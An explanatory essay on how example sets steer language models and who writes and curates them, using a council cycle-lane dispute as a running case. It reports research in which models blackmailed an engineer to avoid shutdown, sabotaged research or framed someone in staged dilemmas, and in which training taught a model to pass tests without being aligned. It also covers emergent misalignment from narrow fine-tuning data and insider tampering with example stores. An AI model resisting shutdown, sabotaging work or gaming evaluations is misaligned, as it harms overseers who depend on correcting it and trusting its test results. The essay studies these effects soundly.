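# Who should curate the example sets that steer deployed AI models

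## What is an example set, and how does it steer a model?

An example set is a collection of sample inputs, each with good, bad or ranked answers, that an organisation chooses to steer a language model. The organisation may be the developer that trains the model or a deployer that uses the finished model in a product or service. Many examples settle routine matters, such as how long an answer should be or how to write a date. Others settle questions on which people disagree, so whoever chooses them also takes a side, or at least decides how the model will talk about the sides.

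*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the standard account of how a language model works. The model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, and software adjusts its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to reduce the prediction error. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It contains the user's question and often instructions from the deployer that the user never sees.

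The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model that has only been pretrained a base model. Such a model is generally not yet fit for practical use. One reason, according to *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023), is that web pages often list one question after another, so a base model given a question may simply continue with more questions. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Han instead got a base model to answer properly by placing a few suitable examples in the prompt.

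A resident might ask the assistant on a city council's website whether Harbour Street should lose its parking to a cycle lane. Part of the answer is on record, such as the number of parking spaces and collisions. The rest depends on how much a cyclist's safety should count against a shopkeeper's trade, which reasonable people dispute. A sample answer to this question is therefore a contested example, one whose right answer depends on a disputed value judgment. This includes a sample answer that lays out both sides and recommends nothing, because a council that has already voted for the lane may think even-handedness is the wrong answer, and so may a parent whose child was knocked off a bicycle there.

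### Examples in the prompt

The simplest way to steer a model with examples is to paste a few demonstrations into the prompt. A demonstration is a sample input paired with the answer the model should imitate, and one placed in the prompt is called an in-context example. The council's curator, whoever decides which examples are added, kept or changed, might write four, and none of them has to mention Harbour Street. One might answer a question about closing a library with the cost, then the objections, then the date of the public consultation. The software puts the four examples before every resident's question, and the model tends to continue the pattern, so its answer about the cycle lane also covers cost, objections and a date. If all four sample answers ended in a recommendation, the model would probably recommend something.

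Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, suggests three to five examples, wrapped in tags that set them apart from instructions. It also advises making them varied enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. If the council's four demonstrations all happen to favor the council, for example, the assistant may do the same even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

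Four examples cannot cover everything residents ask. An example store is a database from which software picks in-context examples to suit each query. Google Cloud's *Example Store overview* describes a commercial one. The software compares the query with the stored examples' search keys by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and puts the best matches into the prompt. A new example becomes available as soon as someone uploads it, without a code change or a new release. Several applications can share one store.

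Google Cloud suggests writing a new example whenever the model misbehaves. Suppose a councillor complains that the council's assistant argued for the cycle lane, and a member of staff writes a more cautious answer and uploads it. The next resident to ask may get a different reply, and so may people who use the council's separate parking-permit assistant, if it draws on the same store of examples.

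With a store, the resident's wording also helps select the examples. Han's store held 9,716 prompts, each with an answer from an OpenAI model. The software fetched about nine per query and placed the closest match last, next to the question. One test prompt asked for a brutal, sweary insult. The two closest matches were requests that the OpenAI model had refused, and the next three were harmless requests that it had answered normally. Han's model sometimes declined and sometimes swore at the user, and Han conjectured that the mix of examples was the cause. Similarly, a resident who asks when Harbour Street will be safe for children could retrieve different examples from one who asks why the council is killing its shops, and the two could get differently slanted answers even if every example in the store looks fair. Staff can at least look up which examples the model received, which Han counts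 as an advantage over fine-tuning.

### Examples in the weights

In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the curator supplies a file of questions and answers instead of putting examples in the prompt. Training software presents each question, compares the model's predictions with the curator's answer token by token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide tells customers to build the training set "to determine what 'good' looks like". OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and recommends starting with fifty, and the training may take minutes or hours. The council's fifty examples might cover street closures, tree felling and school mergers. Afterwards the assistant needs no examples in its prompt, so a journalist who obtained the prompt could not learn from it why the assistant handles disputes as it does.

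OpenAI is ending fine-tuning for its customers. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Once fine-tuning closes, a council that builds on OpenAI's models will be able to change the prompt but not the weights, though it could still train an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

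A demonstration requires somebody to write a good answer. A preference comparison requires only a judgment that one of two or more answers is better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps:

1. Annotators, the people who judge the answers, rank several outputs of the model.
2. The developer combines the rankings if more than one annotator judged the same output.
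3. Training software uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can give any answer a score.
4. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the main model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

For Harbour Street, the model produces one answer that favours the lane on safety grounds and another that lists the arguments without reaching a conclusion. The curator writes little at this stage except the instruction to the annotators, but "Which answer is more helpful?" may well give a different winner from "Which answer better fits council policy?" If six out of ten annotators prefer the answer that favours the lane, the curator can record a win for it, which omits the other four annotators' preference, or can record 0.6. Coyne argues that the choice depends on the annotators' role: their disagreement is noise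 if they stand in for the designers, but should be recorded if they are there to report what a community thinks. The reward model then scores answers about bus gates and market stalls that no annotator has seen.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With or without a reward model, demonstrations normally come first. OpenAI recommends fine-tuning on preferred answers before fine-tuning on comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives a reason: this kind of training can reinforce only the attempts that a model already makes. If the council's model never produces an even-handed answer about the lane, annotators will have no such answer to choose.

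The same guide reports that builders of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training when software can check the answers, as it can in much of mathematics. No software can check whether Harbour Street should lose its parking, so a person has to judge, or a model in a person's place.

Writing and ranking examples takes a lot of labour, which seed examples reduce. A seed example is a human-written example from which a model generates many more, a method that *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) calls seed expansion. For *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, software drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two by the model, and put them in a prompt for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 wrote similar instructions, then inputs and answers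 to go with them. Filters discarded near-duplicates and malformed text, and the rest joined the pool. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. When one of the researchers checked a random sample of 200, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer.

The council's curator could write twenty seeds, including Harbour Street, and get back several thousand answers on everything from bin collection to wind turbines. Nobody at the council is likely to read most of them. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that sets grown this way often inherit the limited variety of their seeds. If all twenty seeds treat street disputes as conflicts between drivers and cyclists, the wheelchair user who needs a parking space outside the pharmacy will probably be rare in the generated answers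 too.

Even a few seed examples about values are hard to write. In *Collaborative Co-Design Practices for Supporting Synthetic Data Generation in Large Language Models*, Candello, Horesh and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot workshop at IBM in which 20 participants wrote seed questions. For each prompt, the participants also wrote a bad ("misaligned") answer, a critique of it and a good ("aligned") answer. One prompt was whether men make better parents than women. The bad answer was that they do, because men earn more; the critique was that this is a stereotype; and the good answer was that anyone can be a loving parent. This question is easier than one about a cycle lane, yet one moderator described telling aligned answers from misaligned ones as very hard.

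### Who can change what, and who can see it

The table gives the usual position for each route. Particular organisations will differ.

| Route | Who can usually change the examples | How fast a change takes effect | Whether outsiders can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples in the prompt | Deployer's staff who can edit the prompt | From the next query after the new prompt goes live | Only if the deployer publishes the prompt |
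| Example store | Anyone with permission to upload to the store | At once | Rarely; staff can look up what the software fetched |
| Demonstrations in fine-tuning | Developer, or a deployer able to train the model | Minutes or hours of training for a small set, plus testing and release | Only if the trainer publishes the set |
| Preference comparisons | Developer, through its choice of annotators, instructions and method of combining rankings | At the next round of training | Rarely |
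| Seed examples | Whoever runs the generating model | After a new round of generation and training | Often for research projects, seldom for commercial models |

People with access to the example store can change it quickly. This makes honest corrections easy, but it also makes insider tampering easy, meaning an unauthorised or concealed change to an example set by someone with legitimate access. Preference training is slower, but it also happens more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers of production systems repeatedly updating comparisons and reward models.

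Outsiders see little of the examples that steer a model, however they are used. Han could only estimate how much data Meta had used to fine-tune its Llama-2 chat models, because Meta had not released the data. Researchers disclose more. Candello and colleagues observe that published work usually makes its seed examples available, although they would like more information about who wrote them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI pledges never to use system messages, which are hidden instructions placed ahead of the conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not cover a council's assistant, even if it runs on an OpenAI model.

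### Examples, pretraining data and rules

People choose pretraining data too, and their choices affect the model. Türkoğlu cites Bender and colleagues' argument that web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that are already dominant. But most pretraining data is a huge amount of ordinary text that nobody has marked as the right answer to a question. A model trained on a newspaper column against cycle lanes mainly learns how such columns are written. If a curator puts the same words into a demonstration, the model learns to answer that way itself.

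A written rule states in general terms what the model should do. The rule "Do not take sides on undecided planning matters" doesn't specify whether Harbour Street still counts as undecided once a committee has voted. An example can settle that case, but it doesn't specify which other cases should be treated the same way. Developers therefore tend to use both. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's rule book for model behaviour, includes sample answers that comply with it and others that don't. Anthropic calls its rule book, the constitution, the final authority on how Claude should behave, and holds that all other training should be consistent with it.

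The rules therefore have formal authority over the examples, but models often learn the rules from examples during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude write scenarios in which a user asks for advice on a difficult problem. Claude drafted an answer to each, then reread it alongside the relevant section and rewrote it to fit. Claude was thus the author of these demonstrations, meaning the person or model that writes or ranks examples, and the researchers were the curators. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. These texts are not an example set, because they resemble pretraining data and don't pair questions with model answers. The researchers found that demonstrations alone were often insufficient.

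### What curation involves

Curation means choosing, writing, editing, weighting and removing examples, and each step can involve a value judgment. Choosing examples decides which disputes the set covers. Leaving out Harbour Street isn't neutral, because Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model reverts to its pretraining habits where later training has gaps. Writing can convey a judgment through a single verb, such as saying that the street "loses" its parking or "gains" a cycle lane. Editing can turn one person's answer into another's under the same label, unless the set records provenance, meaning who or what made each example, when, under which instructions, and how it changed afterwards.

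Weighting determines how much each example or annotator counts. A curator can include one answer ten times, or give cyclists, a minority of the annotators, more weight than is proportional to their number. Coyne notes that weighting groups this way makes little sense if annotators merely extend the designers' views but may be right if they speak for a population.

Removing examples can exclude reasonable answers, even though it looks more like routine cleanup than a curator's other choices do. Some of those involved in the IBM workshop proposed dropping very wordy examples, since these can lead the generating model to make things up. The rule is sensible, but an answer that gives both sides of the Harbour Street dispute will usually be longer than one that gives a single side. Wang and colleagues' filters discarded instances in which the same input had different outputs. This catches errors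 in arithmetic, but it would also discard defensible answers to a question about the cycle lane because they differ.

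## How much can a small set of examples change?

In experiments since 2023, sets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples have greatly changed models already trained on much of the web, so curation matters. The changes have often been wider or narrower than the curators intended, which makes the sets harder to govern than their size suggests.

### From base model to assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference comparisons. They took 750 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They varied the questions widely but kept the answers consistently in the voice of a helpful assistant, and filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

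Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-made examples.

Some of LIMA's behaviour depended on very few examples. Only 13 of its 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests, each with a full or partial refusal and an explanation. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Adding 30 hand-written conversations greatly improved its handling of longer exchanges. One person could probably write either batch within a week. Even 13 refusals reflect a view about what an assistant should refuse.

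Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe URIAL, a method that requires no training. It puts the same three examples and a set of written instructions into a base model's prompt every time. Each sample answer begins with a warm response to the question, lists points in detail, and ends with a summary and a caution. One of the sample questions was how a detective could get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. On 1,000 test instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which Mistral had fine-tuned, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which Meta had fine-tuned and then trained with RLHF.

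Han tested a base model with 13 billion weights on LIMA's 300 test prompts, using software that fetched about nine examples per query. GPT-4 judged the model's answers against DaVinci003's. The model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them, slightly more than a model of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples. When Han picked the examples at random instead of by similarity to the query, the win rate was still 62.9%. So about three quarters of the gain came from showing the model any good answers at all, and the rest from matching them to the query.

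These scores measure how good an assistant each model became, not which side it took in a dispute. On one reading of the results, examples can hardly affect which side a model takes.

### Is it only style?

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use with people. If that explanation were complete, the council's examples would determine little beyond how politely its assistant discusses Harbour Street.

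The most direct evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who took answers written by fine-tuned models and checked, token by token, what the corresponding base model would have put next. With one pair of Llama-2 models, the base model ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed were mostly greetings, connectives, list markers, and words of caution and refusal such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry".

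This count gives every token the same weight, which is misleading for contested questions. After an answer makes the safety case for a cycle lane, for example, the word "However" may determine whether it mentions shopkeepers' objections at all. In the test, the base model also continued from the fine-tuned model's words, so one early change can shape everything after it while the later tokens still count as unchanged. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of answers.

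Style can also affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of fine-tuning that restyles answers and added it to a base model. The model began to set out its reasoning in steps and reached correct answers more consistently.

Other critics attacked the hypothesis from the side of ability. On many tasks, performance keeps rising through a long course of further training, which is odd if the ability was there all along. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that the two camps lacked a shared definition, and proposed one:

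$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to reach a target score on the task. That length includes any examples the program contains. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are hard without a pretrained model need only a short program once one is available.

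Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built short ones for mathematics, translation and instruction-following and measured those. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to perform well on some of the tasks. Models that had only been pretrained often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, but after the developer's later training, far shorter programs could achieve the same results. This suggests that a deployer who starts from a finished assistant can redirect it with very little material.

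The redefinition keeps the finding that small additions can have large effects, but drops the claim that they change only style. It doesn't settle the question for values, because each of the three tasks has an agreed way of scoring answers, while Harbour Street has several rival ones.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The style account had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour far outside that set. The broad effect did not appear in a control experiment where the code was equally insecure but the prompts gave a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. A curator who trimmed the stated purpose from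 each prompt to save space could therefore change what the model learned.

Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It has even appeared after training on unpopular tastes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these examples, in which a user asks the assistant what music it likes and it says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. This example is harmless, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content would approve it.

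*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the effect. The paper's experiments suggest that behaving badly in general is an easier solution for training to find than behaving badly in one field. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed it. They could get a model to learn only the narrow behavior by adding a penalty for drifting from its original predictions.

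Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. But Li and colleagues produced it in models with 14 to 32 billion weights. Different training data may explain part of the difference in results, since earlier work had found the advice sets more effective than insecure code at producing the effect.

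Minor features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length was the main reason a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the researchers could repeatedly move models between good and bad behaviour.

Li and colleagues argue that the spread is at least predictable. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the activations for 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This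 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used whichever layer of the network gave the best fit. Predictions for a single prompt would be less reliable.

The same team also rewrote training sets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing their content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, though a reviewer comparing only the content of the two versions would have found no difference.

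The cause is still unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three rival explanations: the examples strengthen a bad character already latent in the model, the model learns the intent that the data implies, or the training process favours broad changes. The second best fits the harmless-purpose experiment but accounts less easily for the effect of format.

In-context examples may carry a similar risk. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) cites a paper whose title reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broadly misaligned models. Such examples are easy to remove, but it is harder to confirm that a fine-tuned model has been repaired. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies used in production reduced misalignment but left some of it tied to particular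 contexts, including harmless prompts. A model may therefore pass its tests and still misbehave when a user's prompt happens to match one of those contexts.

A saboteur could obviously exploit this effect, but the researchers who discovered it were not looking for it, and a curator could also produce it by accident.

### Examples that don't carry over

Curators more often find that good examples change a model too little. Kutasov and colleagues had this problem when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and fine-tuned the model on them.

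| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the staged dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No additional set | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of set, enlarged | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
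| The advice set without the final rewriting against the constitution | – | 19% |

The assistant behaves well in every transcript used for the second and third rows. In one set, which had several times the effect of the other, it also explains why it acts as it does, weighing its obligations instead of just doing its task. A reviewer who checked only whether the assistant did the right thing in each answer would have approved both sets.

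In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma, so the assistant faces no temptation. Training on this set worked as well as training on one 28 times its size, and it led to better results on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like the test had mostly taught the model to pass the test. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the staged scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

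This suggests that fifty example answers about street closures could make the council's assistant fair on that topic without making it any fairer about school mergers. Examples that explain why both sides deserve a hearing would probably make it fairer on more topics, although Anthropic tested for serious misconduct, not even-handedness.

Anthropic has not solved the general problem. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* reported its successes, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". By this account, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

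The effect of an example set also depends on what the model learns before and after it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the influence of such documents tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. A set that worked on one model may therefore have a different effect on its replacement.

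Another weakness of examples in the prompt is that their effect depends on their position. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, gave ten open-weight models the same five examples in the same order and changed only where the block appeared. Moving the block from just before the user's question to just after it changed more than 30% of answers in question-answering tasks, without improving accuracy. Larger models' answers generally changed less often. On one test of whether a statement follows from another, moving the block to the start of the prompt changed over 20% of answers from a model with 3 billion weights, but under 10% from one with 70 billion.

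The leading models of late 2026 are probably even steadier. But those tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could tell when an answer was wrong. If a software update moved the council's examples and shifted the assistant from neutral to mildly in favour of the lane, no accuracy score would drop.

### Does controlling the text control the model?

Governments have started to treat the text that steers a model as something they can inspect. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 research papers and eight policy documents to examine this approach for system prompts and similar standing instructions. A US executive order of July 2025 requires AI models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral, and lets vendors show this partly by disclosing the system prompt. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models,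 developers give evaluators the system prompt.

Both approaches assume that a reader can tell from the text what the developer intended and how the model will behave. Neumann and colleagues conclude that neither assumption reliably holds. Some papers they review report that instructions reduce unsafe or biased answers. Others find that models stop following instructions in long conversations, follow some rules and not others, or follow a lower-priority instruction over a higher one. Regulating the text therefore does not guarantee the behaviour, and a well-drafted prompt can create what they call a "compliance illusion". Their review catalogues the papers' claims without pooling effect sizes, so it can't estimate how likely a particular instruction is to work.

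The review covers instructions, not example sets. Its argument applies almost unchanged to examples in a system prompt, because the model may also weigh that text differently than a human reader would. It applies less well to fine-tuning. When a question closely resembles one in the set, a demonstration probably predicts what the model will do better than an instruction does.

In situations less like those in the set, examples may be the worse guide, because nothing in them shows how widely they apply and the model may learn a lesson that none of their authors intended. A law requiring the council to publish its examples would let residents object to a slanted answer, but they couldn't tell from the examples alone how the assistant behaves.

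### What a curator can tell from reading a set

Someone who reads the examples carefully can predict the surface features of the model's answers fairly well: their length, layout and tone, and whether they tend to end in a recommendation. The reader can also see gaps in the examples' coverage, and can expect the strongest effects on questions that resemble the examples.

Reading the examples gives much weaker grounds for predicting how far a lesson will spread, or which feature of the examples the model will learn. Specialists who knew far more about training than most curators do were wrong about the effects of training on insecure code. If a model wrote the examples, it may also pass on traits that no reader can find in the text. Measuring distances between activations might help, but the council would need access to the model's internals, and the result would still be only a forecast.

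The curator therefore has to test the model as well as read the set. Neumann and colleagues recommend fixing the pass mark before release, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends testing at intervals during fine-tuning, not only at the end. Most test questions should come from outside the set. After training its assistant on street disputes, the council might ask it about a school merger, a councillor's expenses and a resident's chest pains, then compare the answers with those it gave before training. The council would need to repeat the tests whenever the examples, their place in the prompt or the underlying model changed.

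## Who writes the examples now?

Paid contractors, company staff and volunteers have all written or ranked examples for language models, and models now write a growing share. The writers rarely decide alone what counts as a good answer, because someone else writes their instructions. On contested questions, those instructions can matter more than the writer's own opinion.

### OpenAI's contractors in 2022

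*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of who writes a developer's examples. To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to about 33,000. Roughly 8% of the prompts in the ranking set asked for an opinion and 1% for a moral judgment, so most of the work was probably uncontroversial.

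OpenAI chose these people partly for their agreement with its researchers. The researchers first labelled a batch of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, where "sensitive" covered anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, including politics. They then measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs, and how closely the candidate's rankings of answers did. They also graded each candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about. They loosely applied cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6. A candidate whose considered view of a political answer differed from the researchers' was therefore less likely to get the job.

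The screening may have mattered less than it seems. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same two suppliers without testing them, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers over the older model's about as strongly as the screened group did. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. But because both groups came from the same suppliers, the comparison can't show what other people would have preferred.

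Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there is no record of whether another contractor would have chosen differently.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, besides the contractors' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by extension to OpenAI's. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had an influence because they supplied many of the prompts. OpenAI had drawn its first customers from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups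 was the right source of preferences.

When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Under such an instruction, contractors would tend to rate an answer about Harbour Street that dwells on the uncertainties above one that recommends the cycle lane, whatever they thought of cycle lanes.

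### Employees, volunteers and a worldwide community

Other organisations have used different kinds of authors and published the results. Databricks, a data software company, wanted its Dolly 2.0 model to be available for commercial use. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on ChatGPT's output, so Databricks needed examples written by people. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company asked its staff to write them and made the task a game in which employees submitted examples and improved one another's.

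Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited volunteers through an open-source project for *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant, then rated and ranked the replies. For *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) spent a year working with fluent speakers of languages that earlier sets had neglected.

| Set | Size | Authors | Countries | Languages |
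|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 prompt-and-answer pairs | Close to 5,000 Databricks employees | 40 | English |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages, of which 69,614 are assistant replies | Over 13,500 volunteers | Worldwide | 35 |
| Aya | 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs | 2,997 registered contributors | 119 | 65 |

The totals make the authorship look broader than it was. Dolly's contributors worked in 40 countries, but Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that they were mostly men at a technology company and included very few doctors or musicians. A small number of OpenAssistant's volunteers produced a large share of its messages. In a survey of 270 of them, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26, although the survey went out on the project's chat server and so favoured the most active volunteers. Spanish is OpenAssistant's second main language largely because well-known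 figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised the project.

Aya covers the most languages of the three, but very few people wrote the examples in some of them. The median language had 15 contributors. Twelve languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had one volunteer each. Any model that learns from this set alone therefore learns one person's idea of a good answer in Zulu. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that individuals had a disproportionate influence on some languages. The project had no quotas, and its organisers could not recruit more people despite persistent efforts.

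Volunteers also had to follow rules. OpenAssistant's guidelines required anyone writing as the assistant, when asked for its opinion, to give at least two common viewpoints and present none as the assistant's own. Volunteers who ranked answers had to set aside their personal beliefs. A volunteer who supported cycle lanes was supposed to write much the same answer about Harbour Street as one who hated them. The organisers had already made the contested choice that an assistant should stay neutral.

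Where rankers still disagreed, Kilcher and colleagues merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method first orders the pair of answers with the strongest majority, then works down through weaker majorities, skipping any that would contradict the order so far. This produces a single consensus ranking, which suits a reward model but doesn't show how close the vote was.

Incentives can also influence what authors write. Halfway through the Aya project, the organisers added a quality score to the public leaderboard and urged contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became much longer, and because models readily copy the length and layout of their training examples, the new score probably affected the style of every model trained on the set.

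### The workforce in 2026

Contractors still do this work for OpenAI, in far greater numbers. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of them read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. According to leaked documents, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several of ChatGPT's answers. Under an instruction guide, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

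How warm a machine should be towards a lonely user is a value judgment, and reasonable people would disagree about it. In 2022, contractors could not see the context of a prompt. Their current dashboard sometimes includes a summary of what the user has previously asked for and where the user may live. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details first, but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

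A second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), reports, citing an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. They may not use AI for the work, and other contractors check for it by looking for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously quick completion. These reviewers may not use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or tell a suspect what gave the work away. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said it immediately removes contractors once it confirms that they have used AI.

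The rule is meant to ensure that the data records human judgment. If a contractor has ChatGPT choose the better of two answers, the developer records the choice as a human's, and the next model is trained on an earlier model's preferences. OpenAssistant faced the same problem in 2023. Its organisers searched the messages for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and banned volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, but conceded that they could not catch everything. Careless or malicious work is even harder to spot. One contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox about choosing answers at random, or picking the worst on purpose.

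Working conditions help explain the shortcuts. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The report found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

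The survey was small, was run by a union and an advocacy group, and covered workers in several kinds of job, including rating search results for Google, so it can't be assumed to describe OpenAI's contractors. Still, time pressure is likely to do the most harm on contested examples. A worker can check a date format in seconds, but has to read two long answers about Harbour Street closely to notice that one never mentions the shopkeepers.

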